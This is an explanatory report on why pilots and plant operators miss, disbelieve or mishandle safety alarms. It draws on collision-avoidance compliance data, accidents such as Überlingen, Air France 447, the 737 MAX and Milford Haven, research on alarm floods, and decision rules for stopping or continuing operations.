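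Michalski and Drozdowski also checked how close the aircraft came in encounters where they passed within one nautical mile horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. In the 17 encounters where pilots did not respond to a climb advisory, the average vertical distance was 297 feet, and the smallest was 24 feet. When pilots followed the advisory, the average was 625 feet. The difference is in the expected direction, but the second average comes from only two encounters.

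Airline crews did better than others, following 59% of all advisories under Method B, compared with 40% for business aircraft. Michalski and Drozdowski found no clear difference between Airbus and Boeing aircraft. The researchers were particularly concerned about advisories that became stronger or reversed direction during an encounter, because pilots did not respond correctly to more than half of them. However, there were only about 30 of these, and the researchers assessed them only with the stricter Method A.

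Some crews could not have received an advisory. Two weeks of recordings covered 122,068 airline flights. On 0.6% of them, the system was in a mode that gives only traffic alerts, and on 1.4% it was switched off, broken or missing.

### Other estimates

Reports of the same study give different percentages partly because they use different editions and methods. FlightGlobal, an aviation news service, used the first edition and reported opposite responses to 33% of 1,184 advisories. The researchers later removed duplicates and corrected some calculations. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* reports that more than 40% of advisories were not followed correctly, which fits Method B better than Method A.

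An older US estimate is higher. An expert quoted by the US business aviation association (NBAA, 2012) said pilots were complying with 65% to 70% of the advisories that required a manoeuvre. International standards allowed pilots to disregard an advisory only if following it would endanger the aircraft, but FAA guidance in the US also allowed this if they had definitely seen the other aircraft. Some of the US pilots who did not comply may therefore have been acting within the rules.

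Earlier estimates of the share of TCAS resolution advisories that pilots did not follow ranged from 1% to 35%, according to SKYbrary's *TCAS RA Survey*. This wide range suggests that the estimates depend heavily on definitions and reporting systems.

Airlines often collect better data by checking their own crews' responses using flight recorders, but they typically do not share the results. IATA planned to add Method B in 2025 to the dashboard it provides to participating airlines. Publishing the combined results would help, since the EUROCONTROL recordings date from 2020 or earlier.

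Terrain warnings do not seem to have a comparable public record. Accidents show that crews sometimes dismiss these warnings, but not how often. In May 2012 a Sukhoi Superjet on a demonstration flight hit Mount Salak in Indonesia, killing all 45 people on board. The terrain system had begun warning the crew 38 seconds earlier. Indonesian investigators found that the captain had switched the warning off, assuming that the terrain database was faulty. Their simulations indicated that the crew could have avoided the mountain by acting within 24 seconds of the first warning.

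### Überlingen: the controller and the system disagree

On 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo Boeing 757 collided at night near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft had working collision-avoidance systems. They were flying at the same altitude on crossing paths, and the Swiss controller responsible for them noticed late.

| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
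|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews hear "Traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | The controller tells the Russian crew to descend quickly |
| 36 | The collision system tells the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 22 | The system tells the cargo crew to descend faster |
| 13 | The cargo crew reports the advisory by radio, but the controller does not take it in |
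| 8 | The system tells the Russian crew to climb faster |

The cargo crew followed the system's instruction to descend. The Russian crew had already begun to descend when they heard "Climb". The co-pilot pointed out the system's instruction to climb, and the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. Both aircraft kept descending and collided. The controller could not see the advisories on his screen, so he did not know that his second instruction contradicted one of them.

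German investigators listed the Russian crew's descent against the advisory as an immediate cause, along with the controller's late instruction. But they also found the rules incomplete and partly contradictory. The airliner's manual described the controller's instructions as the most important protection against collision and the cockpit system as a backup. The controller was handling two workstations while a colleague rested, and maintenance had disabled the visual conflict alert and the main telephone lines. Controllers in Germany saw the danger but could not reach him.

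A similar conflict had occurred over Japan 17 months earlier. The crew of one airliner descended on a controller's instruction while their collision avoidance system advised a climb, and the other crew descended as their own system advised. The aircraft narrowly missed each other, but the violent manoeuvre injured about 100 people.

Four months after Überlingen, EUROCONTROL told crews in *Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2002) to follow a resolution advisory and notify the controller as soon as possible, but not to manoeuvre on a traffic alert alone. In 2003 ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, clarified in its rules that pilots must follow the advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and must never manoeuvre against it. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change that aircraft's path until the conflict is over. Engineers also improved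 the system's ability to reverse its instructions when one crew does not comply.

These changes settled which instruction has priority, which removed a good reason for pilots to disobey the warning. The European radar recordings show that some pilots still did not comply.

### Air France 447: a warning that stopped during the stall

Air France 447, an Airbus A330, was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals blocked its airspeed probes over the Atlantic. This caused the autopilot to disconnect and the flight controls to switch to a backup mode without automatic stall protection. A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, is too steep. It then loses much of its lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover.

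| Time after the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| First few seconds | The co-pilot at the controls pulls the nose up; the stall warning sounds briefly twice |
| 46 seconds | The warning starts again and sounds continuously |
| About 1 minute 40 seconds | The warning stops after 54 seconds, although the aircraft is still stalled and falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| About 2 minutes 10 seconds | The co-pilot lowers the nose somewhat, and the warning restarts |
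| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea, killing all 228 people on board |

The stall warning used vanes on the fuselage that measure the angle of attack. The vanes are unreliable when air flows past them too slowly, so designers disabled the warning at measured speeds below 60 knots to prevent false alarms. They did not expect an airliner in flight to register such a low speed. But Air France 447 was falling so steeply, with its nose up, that air no longer entered the speed probes properly, and the measured speed dropped below 60 knots.

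The stall warning was inhibited when the measured speed was below 60 knots, so pulling the nose up kept the warning silent by keeping the measured speed low. Lowering the nose, which was the right action, brought the measured speed back above 60 knots and set off the warning again. A pilot who did not understand the inhibit could easily have concluded that lowering the nose was causing the stall.

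The inhibit cannot explain why the crew did not recover at first, because the warning had already sounded continuously for almost a minute before it stopped. The crew never mentioned the stall warning on the cockpit recording, so nobody can tell whether they failed to register it, thought it was false or misunderstood it. French investigators suggested several reasons: the crew had little experience of stalls at high altitude, the first short warnings could have seemed false, and the crew could have taken the aircraft's shaking as a sign that it was flying too fast. At times the flight director, a display that guides the pilot's control movements, also showed nose-up commands.

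The investigators recommended a review of how the stall warning works at very low measured speeds, and more training in manual flying at high altitude. Aircraft manufacturers had already revised the stall procedure in 2010 to put lowering the nose first. Earlier training had emphasised full power and losing as little height as possible. A US rule adopted in 2013 required airlines to train pilots in full stalls and unreliable airspeed by 2019. European regulators introduced similar training, including practice in handling surprise.

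### When the warning itself may be wrong

A faulty sensor can cause a false stall warning, so pilots cannot simply learn to believe every one. False stall warnings occurred in both 737 MAX accidents, in 2018 and 2019.

On 6 July 2026, the crew of a British Airways A320 received two stall warnings while approaching London Heathrow. One of the aircraft's air data reference units, which calculate speed, altitude and angle of attack from sensor data, had failed. This failure triggered the first warning, according to BEA's *Serious incident to an Airbus A320 operated by British Airways*, a preliminary notice from the French accident bureau. The crew flew on in a backup control mode and made an urgency call. A second warning came at 3,000 feet, followed by what the notice calls a "possible aggressive recovery", and the crew upgraded their call to a Mayday. Aero Corner's *An Air Data Failure Set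 Off Stall Warnings* reported that the aircraft landed with no injuries or damage.

The UK's accident investigators, the AAIB, had provisionally classified the event as a serious incident and were still investigating at the end of July 2026, according to *AAIB untersucht Mayday-Notfall bei British Airways* (2026). The preliminary account does not establish whether the aircraft was close to a stall at the second warning. A firm recovery may have been necessary if it was, but otherwise the manoeuvre may have been more dangerous than the condition that prompted it, since an aircraft at 3,000 feet has little height to lose.

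In an earlier incident, in June 2019, a British Airways Boeing 747 flying from London to Phoenix lost reliable airspeed readings at the top of its climb. The crew got overspeed warnings, which call for slowing down, as well as a false stall warning. They correctly carried out the procedure for unreliable airspeed, but they also carried out the stall procedure, which the AAIB found was not required. Investigators suspected a fault in one of the air data computers but could not reproduce it. In response, Boeing added information to its unreliable-airspeed procedure.

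Pilots can check doubtful readings by comparing independent instruments and setting a nose angle and engine power known to keep the aircraft flying safely. These checks take time, and a pilot close to the ground may have to lower the nose before finishing them. The correct response to a resolution advisory is simpler because a pilot has no equally good way to check where the other aircraft is going or what its crew will do.

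### Why pilots respond late or not at all

A popular explanation is startle, a brief involuntary reaction to something sudden and intense, such as a loud noise. Surprise can last longer because the person has to work out why events do not match what they expected.

Simulator experiments provide good evidence that surprise makes pilots perform worse. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested 18 airline pilots on stalls, engine failures and wind shear. The pilots responded well when these events came in the way they had practised, but their responses were slower and more varied when the events came unexpectedly. Landman and colleagues (2017) had 20 airline pilots recover from a stall both when they had been told it was coming and when they had not. Although all of them had practised beforehand, they had more trouble following the recovery procedure when the stall surprised them.

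Surprise probably explains some late responses to resolution advisories, because a pilot may go years without hearing one outside a simulator. A startle reflex is too brief to explain well why some pilots still had not responded after 12 seconds. They may have remained confused, decided not to comply, or been unable to manoeuvre as instructed. Radar cannot distinguish these cases, and Michalski and Drozdowski did not study the reasons.

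Under Method A, pilots followed 27% of climb and descend advisories below about 10,000 feet, but only 16% above 29,000 feet. This is evidence against the common theory that pilots disregard advisories because they can see the other aircraft. If that were the reason, compliance should be better at high altitude, where aircraft close faster and are harder to spot. The high-altitude figure comes from 68 advisories, and it does not rule out visual contact in individual cases. According to FlightGlobal, the pilots' association IFALPA warns that the aircraft a pilot sees may not be the one on the display. The Army crew at Washington probably made this kind of mistake.

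Disbelief is a more convincing explanation for level-off advisories, because pilots often have good reason to think the alert is unnecessary. Many of these advisories come when an aircraft is approaching its assigned altitude quickly and the crew already plan to level off 1,000 feet short of another aircraft. Michalski and Drozdowski mention a common view that pilots don't comply until they reach their assigned altitude. Their data fit this view fairly well, since more than half of the pilots whose response to an upward level-off advisory was weak at eight seconds were following it fully four seconds later.

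Training can help pilots handle surprise and disbelief, but only if it resembles the real event. Pilots who know that a simulator session includes a stall don't practise recognising one, and if every warning in training is genuine, they don't learn when to doubt one. The two simulator experiments support less predictable training, though neither measured its effect on accidents.

Crews can also avoid many unnecessary level-off advisories by slowing their climb or descent before they reach the assigned altitude. They then have less vertical speed to lose if they get a real one. The controllers' association IFATCA asks controllers not to make pilots hold a high vertical speed all the way to the new altitude unless necessary.

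## What happens when many alarms sound at once?

A resolution advisory usually gives one instruction about one danger, but a fault in a refinery or in an aircraft's own systems can set off many alerts within seconds. The operator then has to work out which ones matter and whether they share a cause. The process industries call this an alarm flood. *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from the IChemE Safety Centre, a chemical engineering body, defines a flood as more alarms than an operator can effectively manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes. The flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

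### One fault, many alarms

Pipes, heat, power and control signals connect the parts of a plant, so a fault in one part soon disturbs the others. Suppose a reactor's cooling-water pump stops and the standby pump fails to start automatically.

| Seconds after the pump stops | Alarm |
|---|---|
| 0 | Cooling pump A stopped |
| 3 | Cooling-water pressure low |
| 5 | Cooling-water flow low |
| 10 | Standby pump B failed to start |
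| 60 | Reactor temperature high |
| 80 | Reactor pressure high |
| 90 | Product temperature high |
| 120 | Product flow low |

The fourth alarm is the most useful, because the operator can restore cooling by starting pump B by hand. The reactor pressure alarm probably has a higher priority and a more urgent sound, but it reports a consequence of the fault. If the screen lists the newest alarms first, four newer alarms will soon push the useful one down the list.

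An automatic shutdown can cause far more alarms than this. Engineers usually choose alarm limits for a running plant, so when the plant stops, flows and pressures across it fall below their limits at once. The engineering dissertation *Best practice management of industrial process control alarm floods* (Guy, 2016) cites British research from 1997 on a new plant that typically produced 3,000 to 4,000 alarms in the ten minutes after a shutdown, or five to seven a second. At another site in that research, an operator who was receiving about 100 alarms an hour missed one for a high tank level, and the tank overflowed into a drain and polluted the sea.

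A display that shows only a few alarms at a time can make an alarm flood worse. In April 2009, a gas compressor exploded on an oil production ship off Western Australia. The ship's control room had been getting between 192 and 3,605 alarms a day, on a screen that could show only three at a time. The regulator found that nuisance alarms had led the operator to overlook significant ones.

### How many alarms are too many?

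Most plants take their limits from three documents. ISA-18.2 is the US standard, IEC 62682 is the international standard derived from it, and EEMUA 191 is a guide from a British-based association of equipment users. The IChemE Safety Centre gives these figures for each operator's console:

| Measure | ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 | EEMUA 191 |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes, normal operation | About 1 | About 1 |
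| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 | 20 |
| Share of time in flood | Under 1% | – |
| Alarms that stay on for a day or more | Fewer than 5 | Fewer than 10 |

The US figures are from the 2016 standard, and the EEMUA figures are from the third edition of its guide, published in 2013. EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), the fourth edition, has sections on avoiding alarm floods, grouping alarms and processing them with logic.

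These limits rest largely on practical experience. The IChemE Safety Centre reasons that an operator takes about ten minutes to assess a problem, correct it and see the reading start to recover, and can therefore handle one alarm every ten minutes, or 144 a day. It advises smaller plants and other industries to adjust the figures.

By the same reasoning, the flood limit of ten alarms in ten minutes also seems too high. It allows one minute per alarm, and the operator with the filling tank needed two minutes for one. At that rate, she could keep up only if several alarms had the same cause and she recognised it.

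### The Milford Haven explosion

On 24 July 1994 an electrical storm disturbed the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. According to Guy, the plant's instruments were faulty or unreliable for more than five hours. One control valve was shut although the control system showed it as open, so liquid in part of the plant had no way out. The liquid filled a drum that was supposed to catch it on the way to the flare, where the refinery burned off excess gas. The drum overflowed, a pipe broke, and the escaping liquid and vapour exploded. The explosion injured 26 people and caused £48 million of damage.

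British investigators counted 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, or one every two or three seconds. That was about 25 times the ISA limit for a ten-minute period, and two operators had to deal with them. Priorities were little help because engineers had given high priority to 87% of the plant's 2,040 alarms, compared with a common guideline of about 5%.

*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by the UK safety regulator HSE, concludes that the number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. It also criticises the control room's screens for giving no overview of the process. An overview comparing the flow of liquid into and out of each part of the plant could have shown that liquid was building up, whatever the display indicated about the valve.

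Better alarms alone might not have prevented the explosion. HSE also blamed poor maintenance, a modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when the operators should have shut it down. But the flood of alarms made it hard for the operators to see the evidence that would have justified a shutdown.

### One faulty sensor in the 737 MAX

Aircraft have far fewer alarms than refineries, but one fault can still cause several alerts that seem unrelated. This happened in both 737 MAX accidents, which killed 189 people on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and 157 on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how each began when the angle-of-attack sensor on the captain's side gave a wrong reading, about 20 degrees higher than the other sensor's on the Lion Air flight and 59 degrees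 higher on the Ethiopian one.

The aircraft's computers used this reading for several purposes:

| Use of the reading | What the crew experienced |
|---|---|
| Detecting a stall | The captain's control column shook, a false stall warning |
| Correcting the airspeed and altitude readings | Alerts that the captain's and co-pilot's readings disagreed |
| Controlling MCAS | The nose repeatedly pitched down |

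MCAS was software that moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down when the angle of attack seemed too high. It relied on one sensor at a time and worked only in manual flight with the flaps retracted. A pilot could reverse it with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading was still high five seconds later, it pushed the nose down again. On the Lion Air flight it did so more than 20 times in six minutes. None of the alerts in the NTSB's list identified MCAS or the faulty sensor.

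The correct response was the procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes switching off the stabiliser's electric motor. On the same aircraft's previous flight, a different Lion Air crew noticed that the stabiliser was moving by itself, used the cutout switches to turn off the motor and worked through three checklists. The control column shook for the entire flight, but they landed safely.

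The Ethiopian crew also used the cutout switches, but the aircraft was already so badly out of trim that they had to keep pulling hard on the controls. Judging by the recorded data, the switches were no longer in the cutout position about half a minute before impact, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

### What Boeing had assumed about the pilots

In its safety assessment, Boeing assumed that pilots would easily recognise an unwanted stabiliser movement, immediately counteract it with the trim switches, and follow the runaway procedure if it continued. These assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance, and Boeing used them for all its models. Because of them, it classified the failure as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". A higher classification would have meant stricter design requirements.

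Boeing also tested pilots in a simulator. Engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, but did not simulate the sensor fault that could cause the movement. The pilots therefore had no shaking column and no airspeed or altitude alerts, and had one clear problem to solve rather than the several that the accident crews faced at once.

The NTSB found that the crews on the three flights responded differently from one another and that none responded as Boeing had assumed. It noted that multiple alerts can increase workload, but it did not show how much they contributed. MCAS's repeated movements would have been difficult to handle even without the other alerts. The clearest lesson is that to learn how pilots will respond to a fault, a manufacturer has to simulate everything the fault does.

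### What has changed since

In September 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. They included changes to design, procedures or training wherever pilots might not respond as Boeing had assumed, and similar reassessments of most other airliners (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2019). The NTSB also asked for better methods of testing such assumptions, and for diagnostic tools that show pilots more clearly which failure to deal with first.

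Boeing rewrote MCAS to compare both sensors and to act only once each time the angle of attack rises too high. The wider alerting system was harder to change. A US rule requires that crews be able to detect and understand cockpit alerts even when several occur at once, but the FAA had let the MAX keep parts of an older design because the plane was a version of an existing aircraft.

A 2020 law required new airliners to have an alerting system that separates warnings, cautions and advisories and helps the crew decide what to do first. Aircraft already in certification had two years to finish without one. The MAX 7 and MAX 10 missed that deadline, and in December 2022 Congress exempted them in exchange for two additions to the whole MAX fleet. One is an enhanced angle-of-attack system, which calculates a third value from other instruments to check the two sensors. The other lets the crew turn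 off a false stall or overspeed warning.

The FAA certified the MAX 7 in August 2026 (Digital Journal, *US regulators grant long-awaited Boeing 737 MAX 7 certificate*, 2026) and the MAX 10 on 20 October. The second approval started the deadlines for upgrading US-registered aircraft (EconoTimes, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX-10, Triggering Safety Upgrade Deadlines*, 2026). Airlines have three years to modify the aircraft they already fly.

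The third value should prevent some false alerts, which is better than helping pilots cope with them. Letting pilots silence a warning is riskier. It would have removed a serious distraction from the Lion Air cockpit, but the captain who flew into Mount Salak had switched off a warning he believed was false. Neither change helps MAX crews prioritize alerts, as the 2020 law requires newer designs to do.

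### Estimating the chance of a missed alarm

Engineers who assess the safety of nuclear plants need to estimate the chance that an operator misses an alarm. Many have used a table in Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (1983), which the US nuclear regulator published as NUREG/CR-1278. The table covers annunciators, panels of labelled lights that flash while a buzzer sounds. When several lights come on close together, the chance that the operator fails to act on one depends on when she gets to it.

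| Order in which she gets to the alarm | Chance that she fails to act |
|---|---|
| 1st | 0.01% |
| 2nd | 0.1% |
| 3rd | 0.2% |
| 4th | 0.4% |
| 5th | 0.8% |
| 6th | 1.6% |
| 7th | 3.2% |
| 8th | 6.4% |
| 9th | 13% |
| 10th or later | 25% |

If nobody knows the order in which she will take n alarms, the chance of failing to act on any particular one is the average of the first n values:

average chance = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

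For the eight alarms after the cooling pump stopped, the operator's chances of failing to act on each one add up to 12.7%, an average of 1.6% per alarm. If she takes the alarms in the order they arrived, she gets to the one about pump B fourth and has a 0.4% chance of failing to act on it. If she starts with the newest and loudest and gets to the pump B alarm last, the chance is 6.4%.

If engineers combined the first four alarms into one, "Cooling lost: start pump B", and suppressed the two about the product, three alarms would remain. The average chance of failure would fall to 0.1%, about a fifteenth of what it was. The benefit would be smaller for an experienced operator, because the handbook counts several alarms as one if she recognises them as a single event.

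The values are expert estimates, and the handbook gives them an uncertainty factor of ten in each direction, so the 1.6% could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 16%. The table also covers only whether the operator acts at all, so an operator who does the wrong thing counts as a success. The table is least believable for large floods, because its average never exceeds 25% and so is the same for 50 alarms as for the 275 at Milford Haven. It is more useful for comparing two designs with a few alarms each than for predicting how often operators will fail.

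### Removing, suppressing and grouping alarms

In alarm rationalisation, engineers review a plant's alarms one by one and set their priorities. A full review takes a lot of work, so the IChemE Safety Centre suggests that existing plants may start with "bad actors", the alarms that sound often and unnecessarily. Many of them chatter, switching on and off as a reading hovers around the threshold. The usual fix is a short delay or a deadband, which is a gap between the level that starts the alarm and the level that clears it. A tank alarm that starts at 90% and clears at 88% will not sound again every time a ripple crosses 90%.

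This work makes ordinary shifts quieter, but it may do little to reduce alarm floods. Many of the alarms that sound after a shutdown are silent in normal operation, so they never appear on a list of bad actors. Engineers can instead suppress these alarms according to the state of the plant. For example, the system can hide a pump's low-flow alarm when the pump is off on purpose. Guy analysed 92 days of alarm records and estimated that targeted suppression could cut the alarm rate by 30%.

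Suppressing alarms is dangerous if the system has incorrect information about the plant's state. On Air France 447, for example, low measured speeds silenced the stall warning. At Milford Haven, the control system showed the wrong position for a valve, and a suppression rule that relied on that position could have hidden the alarms the operators most needed. Suppression rules should therefore use more than one measurement.

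Grouping is safer in one respect, because the operator still gets an alarm, but a group can hide detail. In the example, replacing the first four alarms with "Cooling water fault" would leave out the failed standby pump. Another method marks whichever alarm came first, which often points to the original fault. Here it would highlight pump A, so she would know the cause but not the remedy.

### Testing rationalisation and AI support

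*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of some of these remedies on a simulated formaldehyde plant. The 92 participants, mostly chemical engineering students, each handled three faults. The first two caused few alarms. The third, a cooling failure, set off a flood of alarms, and participants had to spend 18 minutes keeping the reactor from overheating.

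The first group had the original alarms and paper procedures. The second had rationalised alarms, the third had these plus on-screen procedures, and the fourth had both plus an AI system. The AI system detected the fault early, explained the likely consequences and gave a shortened list of steps for the situation.

The AI system helped when there was no flood. With the first two faults, participants who had it reacted and recovered faster than the third group and had fewer alarms to deal with. In the flood it made no clear difference to how many succeeded. The researchers estimated each group's chance of success with two statistical models, a Bayesian network and a logistic regression:

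| Support | Second fault (Bayesian) | Flood (Bayesian) | Flood (regression) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original alarms, paper procedures | 69% | 22% | 31% |
| Rationalised alarms, paper procedures | 87% | 52% | 38% |
| Rationalised alarms, on-screen procedures | 86% | 36% | 43% |
| The same, with AI | 91% | 31% | 45% |

The models rank the kinds of support differently for the flood. Amazu and colleagues emphasise the Bayesian result and suggest that familiar paper procedures may have helped. The AI system ranks best in the regression, but the regression treats the group number as a quantity, which pushes its estimates towards a steady rise from the first group to the fourth. Comparing error rates directly is more informative. In the flood, only the change from original to rationalised alarms made a statistically significant difference (p = 0.034), and this was one of 31 tests on those two groups,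 so it could be due to chance.

The study is therefore modest evidence for rationalisation and doesn't show whether AI support helps in an alarm flood. With about 22 people in each group, it could easily have missed a real benefit. Experienced operators might also use the advice differently.

Amazu and colleagues also tried to predict which participants would fail, using only data that a control system could record, such as response times and the number of screens opened. Their Bayesian network classified 89.5% of cases correctly, while always predicting success would have been right in 72%. The number of alarms was the best predictor, followed by which fault had occurred. How quickly participants first reacted did not help predict failure.

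These results do not yet provide an early warning that an operator is in trouble. The researchers counted alarms over the whole exercise, and a participant who lets the reactor overheat sets off more alarms, so the count partly reflects the failure it is supposed to predict. Failures were also common, at 28% of cases. In a control room where operators failed 1% of the time, only about 12% of alerts from a predictor with the same detection and false-alarm rates would be correct.

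### Setting targets for floods

A plant can meet some of the usual limits and still have a severe alarm flood. Five hours of continuous flooding, about as long as the disturbance at Milford Haven, is 0.7% of a 30-day month, which is within the 1% limit. The limit on the peak number of alarms in ten minutes would show that something had happened, but not how long it lasted or the total number of alarms.

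In June 2024, after investigating a 2022 refinery fire in Ohio that killed two workers, the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) asked ISA to add targets for alarm floods to its ISA-18.2 standard. According to the CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2025), the targets should cover the number of floods and the duration, alarm count and peak rate of each one. At a minimum, the board wants the standard to define a peak rate above which a plant has to improve its alarms. ISA agreed and supplied a plan and timetable. In May 2025 the board rated this response acceptable but kept the recommendation open.

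## How do operators decide whether to stop or carry on?

An operator who cannot keep up with alarms, or cannot tell whether one is true, can often stop the process. Stopping is usually safer, but it causes some losses, and most stops turn out to have been unnecessary. The decision depends on how likely the danger is, how much harm a stop would prevent and how large the losses from a needless stop would be.

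The rule for answering an unreliable alarm also works for stopping a process. For the woman with the filling tank, let p be the chance of an overflow, C the cost of a needless delay and L the cost of an overflow. Carrying on costs pL on average and stopping costs (1 − p)C, so she should choose the cheaper:

stop when p > C / (C + L)

If a delay costs £1,000 and an overflow costs £200,000, then C is 1 and L is 200, so the limit is 1/201, or about 0.5%. She should close the valve even if she is 99% sure that nothing is wrong.

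Most of the stops an operator makes under this rule may be unnecessary. When the chance of danger is right at the limit, 200 of every 201 are. A manager who looks only at the results will see an operator who keeps interrupting production for no reason.

### What the rule leaves out

Stopping can itself be dangerous. Closing the valve could damage the pump, and shutting down a refinery unit puts it through large changes in temperature and pressure. If stopping has a probability q of causing an accident as bad as the overflow, the rule becomes:

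stop when p > (C + qL) / (C + L)

If q is 1%, the limit rises from 0.5% to 1.5%. Even if delays did no harm, she should carry on whenever stopping is more likely to cause an accident than to prevent one.

The rule also leaves out the option of checking first. Suppose a check is free and always right, but takes so long that one real overflow in ten happens before she can act on the result. The average loss is then 20p if she checks first and 1 − p if she stops at once. She should check first if the chance of danger is below 4.8%, and stop first and check afterwards if it is higher. People under pressure may instead look for more confirmation as the danger becomes more likely.

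The operator may also face consequences that the organisation does not. If she shuts down a unit, she has to explain the lost production, while nobody may ever know that she prevented an accident. If the prospect of blame makes a needless stop feel 20 times as bad to her as it is for the organisation, she will wait until the chance of an overflow is about 9%. She also has to estimate that chance herself, and it is hard to tell 0.3% from 3% in a noisy control room. For some decisions, organisations therefore set the limit in advance.

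### Deciding before take-off

An airliner on its take-off run typically gains 3 to 6 knots every second, so the crew has very little time to consider a fault. They use a decision speed, called V1, that they know before the run begins. *Rejecting a Takeoff After V1…Why Does It (Still) Happen?* (van Es, 2010) describes V1 as the highest speed from which the aircraft can stop within the distance given in its manual, and the lowest from which it can safely take off after an engine failure. Some airlines and manufacturers also set a lower speed, usually 80 or 100 knots, so that the two speeds divide the run into three parts.

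| Speed | Reasons to reject the take-off |
|---|---|
| Below 80 or 100 knots | Any failure or warning the crew notices |
| From there to V1 | An engine failure, or a condition that affects safe handling |
| Above V1 | Only a condition that makes the aircraft unsafe to fly, such as the failure of several engines |

The limits become stricter as the aircraft speeds up because stopping becomes more dangerous. A needless stop at 60 knots causes some delay, but one above V1 may send the aircraft off the end of the runway.

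Most modern aircraft also inhibit many system warnings during take-off, typically from 80 knots until the aircraft reaches 1,500 feet. A pilot who sees a warning at high speed may mistake a minor fault for a serious one and try to stop. Inhibiting these warnings prevents this and raises the predictive value of those that remain, so crews should treat any warning that does appear as significant.

Manufacturers also recommend whether to stop or continue after some specific failures. According to SKYbrary's *Rejected Takeoff*, Airbus recommends that crews continue the takeoff after a single tyre failure with no sign of other damage if their speed is above V1 minus 20 knots. A failed tyre weakens the brakes, so the aircraft may need more runway to stop than the crew calculated.

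Many airlines also decide in advance who decides whether to stop. In *A Study of Decision Making and Performance in Rejected Takeoffs* (1992), 24 Boeing instructors and 24 airline pilots faced eight situations near V1 in a 737 simulator. The crews had the least runway to spare when the co-pilot both called and carried out the stop, so Boeing recommended that the captain do both. Van Es points out that only six trials in that comparison used this arrangement, with an experienced captain playing the co-pilot. Boeing became more confident in the advice after later testing an airline's own crews.

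### Rejections after V1

Crews reject about one take-off in 1,800. At that rate, a long-haul pilot would reject one about once every 25 years and a regional jet pilot about once every four. According to training material in ICAO's *Takeoff Safety*, 76% of rejections happen at 80 knots or less and only 2% above 120 knots, but that 2% accounts for most of the accidents in which an aircraft overran the runway.

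For the 2010 study, van Es collected 135 accidents and serious incidents from 1980 to 2008 in which the crew began to stop after V1. In 90% of them, the aircraft did not stop on the runway. This figure overstates the risk of an average late rejection, because the sample left out late rejections that ended without serious trouble. Van Es also judged whether each crew had been right to reject the takeoff, and compared the periods before and after a 1993 training programme by the FAA and the industry.

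| Was rejecting the right decision? | 1980–1993 | 1994–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| No | 51% | 44% |
| Yes | 33% | 32% |
| Unknown | 16% | 24% |

Among the cases that the study could judge, 60% of decisions were wrong in the first period and 58% in the second. The share of wrong decisions among all cases fell mostly because the share of unknowns grew. The rate of these accidents and incidents per take-off fell by about 25%. Better engines, better tyres and the inhibits on warnings may explain this fall as well as the training does.

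Many of the wrong decisions were responses to loud or violent events that were less serious than they seemed. At Frankfurt, a captain felt severe vibration after a bang, concluded that the aircraft was not safe to fly and rejected the take-off just below the speed for a safe climb. A tyre had burst, and the aircraft stopped on the runway. The captain said later that he had never felt such vibration in an aircraft. A crew can identify a simple engine failure from the instruments and then apply the rule for V1, but no instrument shows whether an aircraft is unsafe to fly, so in these harder cases the rule still depends on the crew's judgement.

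Crews can also make the right decision and act on it too late. Qantas tested this in 1970 by failing an engine just before V1 in a simulator without telling the pilots beforehand. In 14% of the trials, more than two seconds passed before anyone called out the failure. In 35%, the pilot then took more than two further seconds to react. Three seconds add 9 to 18 knots, enough to carry an aircraft past V1. In 11% of the accidents and incidents after 1993, the crew decided to stop before V1 but only began stopping after it.

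### Landing from an unstable approach

When a landing approach is unstable, the safe default is to stop. The Swiss Federal Office of Civil Aviation's *Unstabilised approaches* (2025) describes an approach as unstable when the aircraft's speed, height, rate of descent, configuration or alignment with the runway is outside set limits. If an approach is unstable below a certain height, airline policies typically require a go-around, in which the crew abandons the landing and climbs away.

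Crews rarely comply with the rule to go around when an approach is unstable. About 4% of approaches are unstable, and only about 3% of those end in a go-around, according to *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, a report for the Flight Safety Foundation (Blajev and Curtis, 2017). Out of 100,000 approaches, 4,000 would be unstable, and crews would land from about 3,880 of them. The Flight Safety Foundation also cites Airbus and FAA studies that found a similar rate of 2% to 3%.

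Carrying on with a plan after conditions have changed is called plan continuation, or informally "press-on-itis". An earlier study by the foundation found it in 42% of 76 approach and landing accidents and serious incidents from 1984 to 1997. Crews started a go-around in only 17% of the 76. Because the study covered only accidents and serious incidents, it doesn't measure how often pressing on leads to one. The analysts also knew how each flight had ended, which makes the warning signs look clearer than they were to the crew.

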